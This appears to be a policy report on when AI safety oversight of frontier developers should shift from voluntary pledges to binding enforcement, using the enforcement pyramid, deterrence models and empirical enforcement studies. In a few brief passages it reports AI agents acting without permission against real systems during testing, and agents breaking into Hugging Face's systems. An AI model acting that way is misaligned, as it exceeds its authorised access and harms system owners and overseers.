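# When AI safety oversight should move from guidance to binding enforcement

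## What it means to move from guidance to enforcement

Governments oversee the companies that build the most capable AI systems through a mixture of voluntary pledges, official advice and law. An official may have to judge whether a written safety pledge from these companies is still enough, and keep monitoring if it is. Otherwise, someone has to write a legal requirement, decide what happens to a company that breaks it, and give an authority the power and staff to detect violations.

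The United States government has had such a pledge since 29 September 2026, when six companies signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". The White House announced no mechanism to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to punish breaches since 2 August 2026. The Commission now has to decide when to use its powers, while US officials have to decide whether to seek similar ones.

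Both decisions involve terms that people often use loosely. Guidance means advice, codes or pledges that a company can disregard without legal penalty. A binding duty is a legal requirement whose breach an authority can punish or order the company to correct. Enforcement is the use of legal powers to find a breach, order its correction or punish it. A sanction is a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of permission to sell a product.

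Regulators draw the line between guidance and enforcement in different places. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts "the providing of information or advice" as enforcement in *Enforcement decision*, a procedure for its staff. That makes sense for an inspectorate that wants to track everything its inspectors do. It is less useful for deciding when to escalate, because an official who counts advice as enforcement cannot say when guidance ended.

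Whether a requirement is binding is also separate from how detailed it is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) contrasts a broad principle, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, with a specific rule, such as that developers must test models for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. A legislature could enact either. The paper argues that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date sooner. Guidance can also be specific without being binding. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges remain voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

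### An unguarded machine

Suppose an inspector at a British factory finds a power press with no guard over its moving parts. HSE's *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015) gives the inspector several ways to respond. The mildest is to tell the manager, in person or by letter, what is wrong and how to fix it. Ignoring this advice is not itself an offence, but the manager now knows that the missing guard breaks the law.

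The inspector can go further and serve an improvement notice. HSE's *Types of notice* requires the notice to name the relevant legal provision, give reasons and set a deadline at least 21 days away. An appeal suspends the notice. Inspectors may not use it to demand more than the law requires. They put any extra recommendations in a covering letter and mark them as guidance, so the manager can distinguish them from legal requirements.

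If the press could seriously injure someone, the inspector can serve a prohibition notice, which stops its use, immediately if necessary. An appeal does not automatically lift the notice. The inspector has to show only that the activity carries a risk of serious personal injury, not that anyone has broken a law, so the power extends to dangers that no rule anticipated. The inspector can also serve both notices, one to stop the press today and the other to make the company correct the poor maintenance that left the press without a guard. Failure to comply with either is a crime.

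A company can be prosecuted for the original breach as well as for defying a notice. HSE's *Packaging manufacturer fined for second time in less than a year* (2026) reports that a court fined Reflex Flexible Packaging £60,000 in August 2026 after rollers without a fixed guard crushed a worker's hand. The company pleaded guilty to breaching the machinery regulations themselves. It had already been fined £277,500 in November 2025 over a death at another site. The hand injury happened in January 2025, ten months before that earlier fine, so the second fine doesn't show that the first failed to deter.

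A missing guard on a machine can thus lead to a conversation, an order, a shutdown of the machine or a criminal fine. Inspectors choose among these by weighing the risk, the seriousness of the breach, the company's history and the attitude of its management. Scholars of regulation often draw such a range of responses as an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the base and loss of licence at the tip.

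### One company or a whole industry

The factory inspector's actions are all firm-level escalation, meaning a move from advice to sanctions against one company under existing law. Parliament had already made the guard compulsory. Regime-level escalation means turning guidance for a whole industry into law. It requires different evidence and usually a different decision-maker.

The EU has finished moving its regime for general-purpose AI from guidance to enforcement and has begun doing the same with individual firms. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the supervision before that date as very cooperative. By November the Commission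 was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *Global Rules After the Midterms*, reports that campaigners want the Commission to continue up "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. These steps would not require a new statute.

The experience of factory inspectors therefore applies fairly directly to the AI Office but only partly to Washington, mainly because the inspectors' advice is backed by a threat. A manager who receives a friendly letter from HSE knows that an enforcement notice may follow, so the letter's success is little evidence of how well the same letter would work from a government that can't issue notices.

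Binding rules also take longer to put in place through legislation than through inspection. An inspector can stop a press the same afternoon. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the duties for general-purpose models applied a year later, and the power to enforce them came a year after that. A legislature also needs to know something about the industry as a whole, because its laws bind careful companies along with careless ones, while an inspector judges one firm on its own record. Inspectors' knowledge of how companies behave once a penalty is possible still helps legislators decide what a new law should contain.

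A government that has only a company's pledge still has some leverage. It can threaten to legislate, and general law continues to apply. For example, OpenAI faces a class action under a Californian computer-fraud statute because its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October 2026, the White House task force on AI told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). How seriously a company takes such a warning depends on what it thinks the government could do next. Duball reported in September that Congress was at an impasse and the president opposed federal legislation, so a company could reasonably have concluded that the government could do little.

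Industry does not always resist regime-level escalation. In June 2026, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. A company may well prefer a law that also binds its competitors over a pledge that only conscientious companies keep. It may also hope to shape that law, and officials should consider both motives when they read such proposals.

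### What frontier developers do, and who checks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that run on them, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The models that qualify change as the technology improves, so lawmakers look for a measurable threshold. California's frontier AI law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

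Most proposals for pledges and laws in this area draw on the same few practices. One is the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Testers give the model such a task under controlled conditions and see how far it gets. These tests carry their own risks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (a government testing body) and two developers each described agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during testing. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

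A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards apply at each level of model capability. The developer uses evaluations to determine which level a model has reached. For instance, it might commit to tightening its security before releasing a model that passes a certain test for weapons knowledge.

An incident report is an account, usually to a public authority, of something that went wrong, such as an agent accessing a system without authorization or a thief copying a model. What gets reported depends on how the law defines an incident. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", a category with no direct counterpart in EU law. A comparison of the two regimes by Gomez and colleagues, which Schwab and colleagues cite, found no duty in either to report near misses. An official who relies on incident reports to decide whether a pledge is working will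 therefore see only the events that the definition covers.

The AI Office has the strongest legal position of any overseer because it can demand information and access to models, fine a provider, or take a model off the market. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models for the federal government, while the White House task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, follows up the accord with its signatories. Testing a model is separate from having authority over its developer, and most places lack that authority. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. The study excludes the United States and China,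 which build most frontier AI, so its figures describe only the countries that receive it.

### Between a pledge and an enforced law

In *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, Lobel (2025) calls the range from softer to harder regulation "neither binary nor static", and several current arrangements for frontier AI fall between the two ends.

A pledge is the weakest of them. A company that breaks its word to the government risks embarrassment and perhaps a harsher law later. Even that depends on outsiders knowing what the company promised. In August 2026, after a White House meeting with the leading developers, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the terms were secret.

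A published safety framework is better in this respect because anyone can compare the company's conduct with the text. But the company wrote the framework and can rewrite it, possibly just when a safeguard becomes expensive. A legislature can make such a framework binding without changing its text, by making it unlawful for the company to depart from its own policy.

A regulator can also issue a code of practice that firms may follow to show that they comply with a law. HSE has used such codes for machinery and much else, and HSE (2024) explains their legal effect. An employer who follows an approved code does enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers. The employer may use another method, but if HSE prosecutes and proves a departure from the code, the burden of proof shifts to the employer to show that the other method also met the law. Otherwise, the court will find the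 employer at fault. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is similar in that providers can sign it or satisfy the Act in some other way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Calling the code "voluntary" is accurate but somewhat misleading, because providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign.

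A legal duty can also take effect before anyone has the power to enforce it. From 2 August 2025 the providers of the most advanced models had to notify the Commission of them and to assess and reduce their risks, but for a year the Commission could not punish providers that failed to do so. It spent that year receiving information and holding what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. These remain its preferred first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. A grace period gives companies time to prepare and the regulator time to hire, but it also leaves the regulator unable to punish failures if the danger arrives early. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* includes one trade group's complaint that the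 first autonomous AI intrusion on record came only days before the power to fine took effect. By 11 September a Commission spokesman was telling reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Some duties are written into law but never become enforceable. When a British inspector finds an unguarded machine in a government department, the inspector serves a Crown notice, which follows much the same procedure as an ordinary notice and appears in the same public register. But it has no legal force, and HSE cannot prosecute the department for ignoring it. Anyone judging a new AI law should check whether it gives someone the power to enforce its duties, because a law can say "must" throughout without doing so.

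### The order of the decision

An official deciding whether to make a voluntary pledge binding does best to study first how regulators in other industries move from advice to sanctions, what effects researchers have measured, and what happened when regulators acted too late or too early. The official then needs to judge how well anyone understands the AI risk in question, because a legislature that misunderstands a danger is likely to impose the wrong duty.

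The official next considers the consequences of two possible errors. An early error makes a duty binding that turns out to be needless, ineffective or harmful, while a late error leaves a duty voluntary until after avoidable harm has occurred. How much worse one error would be than the other affects how much evidence the official should wait for, and so which signals to watch. A signal is any observation that bears on whether to escalate. Some signals can serve as triggers, for which the official sets a threshold in advance and states the response that must follow. The threshold has to allow for lead time, the interval between the decision to escalate and the day the new duty takes effect. The EU's experience suggests that lead time can run to years.

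The last step is to choose which duties to make binding first, because that choice draws on all of these judgments. The report then uses the American and European events of 2026 to test whether the method would have helped an official at the time.

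## How regulators climb from advice to sanctions

Regulators and scholars argued for years about whether companies obey the law because officials persuade them or because they fear punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, answered that a regulator needs both methods and must work out when to use each. Under their theory, the regulator starts with persuasion, gets tougher if the company does not cooperate, and relents once it does.

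### The enforcement pyramid

The enforcement pyramid in Ayres and Braithwaite's book has six levels. At the base, the regulator explains what the law requires and tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. After that it suspends the company's licence and, at the tip, revokes it permanently. The width of each level represents the share of enforcement that happens there, so most cases should end at the bottom. Ayres and Braithwaite offered these levels only as an example, which they thought might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but not banking.

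They had three reasons for putting persuasion first. It costs less than prosecution, and a mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also leads companies to look for loopholes, which the state then closes with increasingly specific rules. And where technology changes faster than regulators can revise the rules, inspectors have to rely on persuasion for whatever the rules do not yet cover.

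The remaining reason to start gently and escalate if necessary is that inspectors don't have to guess people's motives. Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had interviewed executives and followed inspectors around nursing homes and coal mines. Some nursing home managers made expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, because they thought the improvements were right or because the law required them. These managers became resentful and less willing to police themselves when inspectors treated them as cheats. Other managers cared mainly about money and would exploit an inspector who never punished. Often the same person behaved in both ways at different times, so an inspector could not sort the good from the bad in advance.

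Ayres and Braithwaite also cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped run price controls in the United States during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the 5 percent was credible. These figures are one administrator's impression and aren't a sound basis for estimates about other industries, but they show how prosecuting a few firms could affect many others.

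Persuasion therefore depends on a severe sanction that the regulator rarely uses. An earlier study of ninety-six Australian agencies, which Braithwaite co-wrote, found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them or even prosecuted. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks, and the broadcasting tribunal could close a television station. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and suggested that companies listened to them because of what they could do. The study established only that large powers and mild enforcement often go together, because it could not measure whether the agencies achieved their goals.

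A severe sanction is of little use without milder ones below it. If a regulator's only power is to take a television station off the air, it cannot do so over a minor breach without a public outcry, and the station knows this. Small fines alone are no better. Ayres and Braithwaite criticised the US workplace safety agency for constantly imposing trivial penalties, which antagonised companies without frightening them. They also noted that a company can gain by prolonging negotiations, since each month of talks postpones the cost of complying. Penalties and inspections that increase with delay remove that advantage.

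Once the company complies, the regulator should step back down, because a company that expects hostility whatever it does has no reason to reform. The regulator can do this without forgetting what it has learned. Australian nursing home inspectors, for example, would inspect a home, agree a plan of improvements, return to check on it and then stay away for a year or two. They could start the next visit on friendly terms while remembering how hard they had needed to push last time.

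Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, which corresponds to regime-level escalation. At the base, the industry regulates itself. The next level is enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, the government approves them, and the government steps in if the company fails to enforce them. At the third level, the government writes the rules and decides case by case whether to punish a breach. At the top, it must punish every breach. A law that held frontier developers to their own safety frameworks would sit near the second level. The prospect of stricter law can also lead a trade association to discipline members whose behaviour might bring it on the whole industry.

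### The enforcement game

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) used game theory to show when a company that cares only about money would do better to cooperate with a lenient inspector, even though leniency seems to invite such a company to cheat.

In Scholz's example, a factory decides each year whether to comply with a pollution rule or evade it. The agency decides whether to be flexible, accepting a cheaper method that cuts pollution just as well, or strict, insisting on the equipment the rule names. Scholz based the figures for mutual cooperation and mutual hostility on two cases in California and made up the figures for the other two outcomes.

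| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | Factory pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Factory pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Factory evades | Factory pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Factory pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

Suppose the factory and the agency meet only once. Evading saves the factory $1 million and being strict gains the agency 25 tons, whatever the other side does. So the factory evades and the agency is strict, which results in a cost of $3 million for the factory and a cut of 75 tons. Both would have preferred $2 million and 100 tons. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best individual choice leads to a worse result for both.

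If the game repeats every year, the agency can play tit-for-tat. It is flexible in the first year, and after that it is strict whenever the factory evaded the year before and flexible whenever the factory complied. The factory now has to consider later years. Let *w* be the weight it gives to a dollar of next year's costs compared with a dollar today. In millions of dollars, a factory that always complies pays

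2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2/(1 − *w*).

A factory that always evades pays 1 in the first year and 3 in every later year, or

1 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*).

Compliance is cheaper than either permanent evasion or evasion every other year when *w* is greater than 0.5. Scholz put *w* at about 0.8 for an average industrial company of the time, based on its cost of capital. At that weight, permanent compliance costs $10 million in present value and permanent evasion costs $13 million, so the factory cooperates out of self-interest.

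This result depends on repeated contact. The weight *w* includes the chance of another round, so a factory that would otherwise have a weight of 0.8 but expects only a 60 percent chance of meeting the agency again has a weight of 0.48, and it does better by evading. The same goes for a company that is close to bankruptcy or passing through the country once.

Breaches must also be detectable. Scholz assumed that by the end of each year both sides know what the other has done. If the agency instead notices only a fraction *q* of evasions and stays flexible when it notices nothing, an evading factory pays an average of 1 + 2*q* million dollars in each year after the first. With *w* at 0.8, compliance is cheaper only if the agency catches more than five evasions in eight (*q* > 0.625). If it catches one in ten, the evader pays about $1.2 million a year and does much better than its honest competitor.

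Finally, strict treatment has to hurt firms, and it has to hurt evaders more than cooperators. In another made-up example, where *w* had to exceed 0.67, Scholz added penalties that were lighter for cooperative firms and for firms under flexible enforcement. The threshold fell to 0.24. Raising everyone's penalty by the same amount would have made no difference. Letting cooperative firms save 10 percent of their compliance costs, with no penalties, lowered the threshold to 0.23, while asking slightly more of them in return for leniency raised it to 0.92.

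The agency also has to stay lenient with firms that cooperate. Scholz observed that after a well-publicised disaster, agencies under public pressure often crack down on every firm, including those that cooperated. A company that expects this has less reason to cooperate beforehand.

### How large a penalty has to be

Economists estimate whether a penalty will deter a company by multiplying it by the chance of having to pay it and comparing the result with the gain from the breach. If a company saves $2 million by skipping a safeguard and the regulator catches one such breach in ten, a $20 million fine has an expected cost of $2 million, so the fine must be above $20 million to deter. A $3 million fine adds only $300,000 to the expected cost, even though it may look severe.

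In *No Soul to Damn*, the American law professor Coffee (1981) pointed out that the fine needed to deter a company can exceed everything it owns. He called this the deterrence trap. Suppose the company in this example is worth $12 million. A $20 million fine threatens it no more than a $12 million fine would, since it can lose only what it has. Its expected cost is at most $1.2 million, so the breach is still profitable. Courts can imprison a person who cannot pay a fine, but they cannot imprison a company.

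How often the trap matters depends on how often companies get away with a breach, which Coffee thought was common. Price-fixing is relatively easy to discover because it involves several firms and many employees, and it leaves traces in market prices. A safety breach, by contrast, can stay inside a single company. Its employees may see their decision as a matter of judgement, and people harmed by the product may never learn the cause.

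Much of the cost of a very large fine also falls on people who did nothing wrong, such as shareholders, so judges hesitate to impose one. Coffee recommended prosecuting responsible executives along with the company, partly because each defendant then has a reason to give evidence against the others. Better detection also helps. If the regulator in the example above caught half of all breaches, any fine over $4 million would deter, and the $12 million company could pay it.

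### A written procedure: HSE's model

Under the pyramid, inspectors escalate, but it doesn't specify where they should start with a given hazard. The *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* (2013) gives HSE inspectors a procedure for deciding where to start. One of its examples is a lathe with an exposed, spinning metal bar and no guard to keep people away.

The inspector first asks whether there is a risk of serious personal injury. If there is, the inspector deals with it before anything else, and can prohibit the work or seize the dangerous article. The inspector then goes through the rest of the model to decide what further action the company should face.

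The next step is to measure the risk gap, the difference between the actual risk and the risk that would remain if the company obeyed the law. The inspector judges both risks by how bad an injury could be and how likely it is. A worker who touched the bar could die, and under the model, the actual risk is a probable serious injury. A proper guard would reduce the likelihood to nil. A chart converts this difference into one of four grades, and the lathe gets the highest, "extreme". The grade reflects the harm that could happen, so a company gets no credit at this stage for having avoided harm by luck.

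The inspector then considers the standing of the standard that the company failed to meet. A defined standard appears in legislation or an approved code. An established standard is one that HSE or the industry has published or that is commonly known. An interpretative standard is one that an inspector has to work out from general principles or that HSE's specialists have not published. Together with the risk gap, this gives the expected action:

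| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal | Spoken warning | Spoken warning | Spoken warning |

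Regulations explicitly require a guard on a rotating stock bar, so the standard for the lathe is defined. The company can expect an improvement notice and possibly prosecution.

Inspectors consider the company's record only at this point. They look at past incidents, earlier enforcement, the general condition of the site, whether anyone suffered serious harm, and whether the company broke the law to save money. Based on these factors, they usually keep the expected action or move it one level, for example from a notice down to a letter or up to a notice plus prosecution. They then check whether the result serves the public interest and how it will affect other companies. They can depart from the model if they record their reasons.

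Unlike a simple pyramid, HSE's procedure bases the starting point on risk and uses the company's attitude only to adjust it. When the risk is high and the breach of a well-known standard is extreme, HSE may prosecute without first giving advice.

Any new technology will have few standards in legislation, so an inspector using this model would mostly work in the table's right-hand column, where the same gap often leads to a milder response. Publishing a clear standard would move cases to the left and justify firmer action, even if the legislature left the penalties unchanged.

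### Critics of the pyramid

In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) accepted that the pyramid improved on the old debate over whether to persuade or punish, but found that it left regulators with many problems unsolved. They had interviewed staff at Britain's environment department about seven areas of enforcement. Fisheries were a hard case because boats move around and land their catch at many places, inspectors see only a small share of landings, and quotas depend heavily on what crews report about themselves. Nobody could say how many breaches went undetected, and the pyramid was of limited help with this because it deals with how to respond to breaches that inspectors have already found.

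They also doubted that companies listen to regulators as closely as the theory assumes. Competition or the habits of an industry may influence a company far more than an inspector's tone does. If a regulator already knows that firms that don't respond to advice are causing most of a problem, it wastes time by starting with advice. Messages can also get lost when several authorities oversee the same activity and a company doesn't know which to listen to. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) adds the hypothesis that escalation works as intended only if the regulator can bring the law and people's sense of right and wrong closer together.

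Some critics object that a regulator may lack the money, evidence or political support to climb the pyramid, or that its harshest sanction may be too drastic to use. Baldwin and Black also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that it can be unfair to base punishment on cooperation, because a cooperative company that causes great harm may be punished less than an uncooperative one that causes little. In its model, HSE grades the risk before considering the company's attitude, which partly answers this objection.

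A regulator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees. The Australian study had found that agencies were more cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept returning, and when many inspectors had previously worked in the industry. These conditions help build trust, but they also make capture and corruption easier. Rotating inspectors reduces the danger, but it breaks up the long relationships that cooperation depends on. Ayres and Braithwaite recognized the danger of capture and proposed giving public interest groups a formal place in the process so that they could watch both the regulator and the companies. Critics replied that it is unclear whom such groups represent and that a third party could cause deadlock.

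The most serious objection to gradual escalation for frontier AI is that some breaches leave the regulator no chance to respond before the next one. A regulator playing tit-for-tat accepts one loss before it retaliates, which is tolerable if the loss is 50 tons of pollution. Baldwin and Black argued that where a risk could be catastrophic, escalating step by step may not be feasible, and the regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels of enforcement.

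Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, describes the order of the pyramid as a presumption in favour of trying the lower levels until they fail, so a regulator with good reason may start higher. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who reversed the order when new energy efficiency requirements came in, becoming flexible only after they had learned how firms behaved and whether they were willing to comply.

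Braithwaite also revised the theory to take more account of motives. As Baldwin and Black describe it, the regulator still starts with negotiation. It then keeps negotiating with well-meaning firms, uses deterrence on calculating ones, and revokes the licences of incompetent or irrational ones. The revision addresses the criticism that the pyramid treats all firms alike, but it loses part of the appeal of tit-for-tat, which was that the regulator needed to know only what a firm had done. The regulator must now also judge why the firm did it.

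The reply about catastrophic risks also has a drawback, because it preserves the pyramid by allowing exceptions without specifying which risks justify them. Regulators need another way to decide that, such as HSE's opening question about serious injury. Banking and nuclear regulators go further and set some thresholds for action in advance.

### How frontier developers fit the theory

Frontier developers meet the condition of repeated contact better than most industries, because there are only a handful of them and they can expect to deal with the EU's AI Office for years. But they may care less about the future than Scholz's factory did. A developer that believes a lead of a few months will decide who dominates the market could almost ignore a penalty two years away. On Scholz's figures, a developer would evade the rules if it gave next year's costs less than half the weight of this year's.

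Detection is the weakest point. Much of what a regulator would want to know is internal to the company, such as how thoroughly it tested a model or how well it protects the model from theft. Failures there are more like the safety breach that Coffee thought a single firm could easily hide than like price-fixing. Audits, inspections and whistleblower protections would therefore strengthen every sanction, because a fine of a given size deters more when the company is more likely to have to pay it.

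The developers' wealth makes the classic deterrence trap less likely, since they can pay fines that would destroy a small manufacturer, but they also stand to gain more from breaking the rules. Suppose skipping a month of safety tests brings in $500 million and the chance of detection is one in ten. A fine would have to exceed $5 billion to deter the company. The company could pay that much, but an AI law may cap fines well below it.

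Taking a model off the market avoids this arithmetic. But it may disrupt thousands of businesses that rely on the model, so a regulator might hesitate to do it for the same reason that a tribunal hesitates to close a television station. The AI Office also has milder powers at the levels below, so it has something close to a full pyramid. Using these powers requires money and staff. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, warned poorer countries that severe sanctions are expensive, and a small office facing some of the world's richest companies has a similar problem.

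In the United States, the federal government's accord with AI developers relies on self-regulation, with almost no stronger measures to escalate to. Ayres and Braithwaite predicted that removing the most severe sanctions from the top of an enforcement pyramid would also weaken self-regulation at the bottom.

A frontier AI regulator can easily meet the conditions for capture because it oversees very few companies in one industry, its staff deal with the same people repeatedly, and it competes with developers for experts. It can have friendly relations with the companies and still do its job badly, so an official should ask for evidence of what those relations have achieved, such as safeguards that a developer added or tests that outsiders could repeat.

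A regulator's first step should depend on the breach. A developer that files a safety report two weeks late can get a letter. If a developer is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards have failed their tests, the regulator needs to issue the equivalent of a prohibition notice that same day, however cooperative the company has been.

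## What studies of enforcement have found

In Scholz's enforcement game, a company complies because it expects worse treatment next year if it doesn't. Researchers have since tested parts of this theory, mostly on air pollution and workplace safety, where regulators oversee thousands of sites and companies have had to report to them for decades. None of these studies follows companies through every level of an enforcement pyramid, but together they show which parts of the theory have empirical support.

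### Harsher treatment for repeat violators

In 2011 someone at a large Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other pollutants. Until then the refinery had committed only minor violations, but after this leak regulators classed it as a "high priority violator". The next year it had a small release much like its earlier ones, and the regulators doubled the fine because of its new status. The refinery returned to normal treatment in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control.

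*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated how much pollution this kind of escalation prevents. In the working paper, first issued in 2018, Blundell and colleagues explain how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state partners applied the Clean Air Act at the time. A plant that broke the rules was classed as a regular violator and could expect more inspections. Regulators moved it to high priority status for a serious breach or a long record of smaller ones. To leave that status, the plant had to resolve every outstanding violation, including any that would not have put it there.

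The authors had records for 107,705 plants in seven industrial sectors from 2007 to 2013. About 88 percent of the plants stayed in compliance throughout, and only 4 percent ever reached high priority status. Regulators treated the three groups very differently:

| In an average quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
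| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

These averages don't show that escalation works. High priority violators may pay more simply because they do worse things, and the EPA never stopped escalating, so nobody could observe what would happen without it. The authors therefore built a model of the decision a plant faces in each quarter that it is out of compliance. It can pay for better pollution control now, or wait and risk more inspections and fines. Leaving out random shocks, the plant invests when

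*c* < *β*(*L*₀ − *L*₁),

where *c* is the cost of the investment, *L*₀ is what the plant expects regulators to cost it in future if it waits, *L*₁ is the same figure if it invests, and *β* discounts future costs.

The paper calculates *L*₀ and *L*₁ from records of how regulators had treated plants in each situation. It then estimates the values of *c*, and of the burden of fines, inspections and high priority status, that best explain when plants invested. For example, if plants rarely invest even when it would save them a lot of trouble with regulators, the investment must be expensive. For 96 percent of plants, it was as costly as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000.

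The published paper uses these estimates to simulate a regulator that fines all violators alike. Pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same, and total fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep pollution the same. In the working paper, whose figures differ slightly, the share of plants in high priority status rises from 1.3 to 30 percent when escalation ends.

The size of the effect depends heavily on whether plants are assumed to have different costs. When the model gave all plants the same costs, damage rose by only about 21 percent, an increase not much larger than its margin of error. If every plant had the same costs, a regulator could choose one fine that made repairs worthwhile for all of them. When costs vary and the regulator can't see them, a uniform fine is too low for plants with expensive repairs, and these stay in violation year after year.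 Under escalation, plants with cheap repairs make them early, while fines are still low, and the others make them once they reach high priority status. The version with varying costs also fitted the plants' actual behaviour better, which is a reason to prefer the larger estimate.

In the simulation, making the escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high priority violators cut damage by less than 3 percent. Charging every violator for the full damage of its extra pollution would cut damage by 13 percent, but the average fine would be 182 times as high. Regulators who find large fines politically or legally difficult therefore have a good reason to save them for repeat offenders.

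These results come from simulations that removed the stigma of high priority status along with the higher fines, so they don't show the effect of fines alone. The simulations also rely on the assumption that plants correctly predict how regulators will treat them, and on detailed emissions data for only a few of the years.

### A pledge without penalties

Responsible Care, a programme the US Chemical Manufacturers Association began in October 1989, is closer to a voluntary AI pledge than the Clean Air Act is, because the plants in that study could not opt out of the Act. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent over the 1980s. The large companies realised they could not repair the industry's reputation alone, because the public did not distinguish between chemical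 companies.

Members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices between them. The codes required companies to set up these practices but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could meet it by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

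King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies did. They used the emissions reports that US law requires from factories handling large amounts of listed chemicals. The data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, owned by about 1,500 firms, of which between 130 and 160 were members. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions as a quadratic function of its size, fitted separately for each year and branch of the industry. They counted a facility as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted.

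Firms that polluted more than was typical for their type were more likely to be members. From 1990 on, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. That gap was statistically significant in a simpler model but not in a stricter one that compared each firm only with its own record. However, few firms joined or left during the period, so the stricter model had little data for estimating the effect of membership. King and Lenox considered the evidence that members did worse to be weak. They were more confident that the programme had not helped, since members did not do better than non-members in any of the four comparisons.

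The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved no faster than they had before. An official who saw only the total could easily have credited the pledge for the decline. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that stayed outside it.

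One study of a voluntary code concluded that some members had joined for the reputation without making the effort. This is symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts a standard in form but does not change its behavior. It need not be deliberate, since managers may sincerely believe that adopting a code is the same as carrying it out. Symbolic compliance makes a pledge most attractive to the companies that outsiders should worry about, because a careless member looks the same as a careful one.

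King and Lenox acknowledged other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier than they were. The codes also covered matters that emissions data do not measure, such as emergency planning, and the study examined only one programme.

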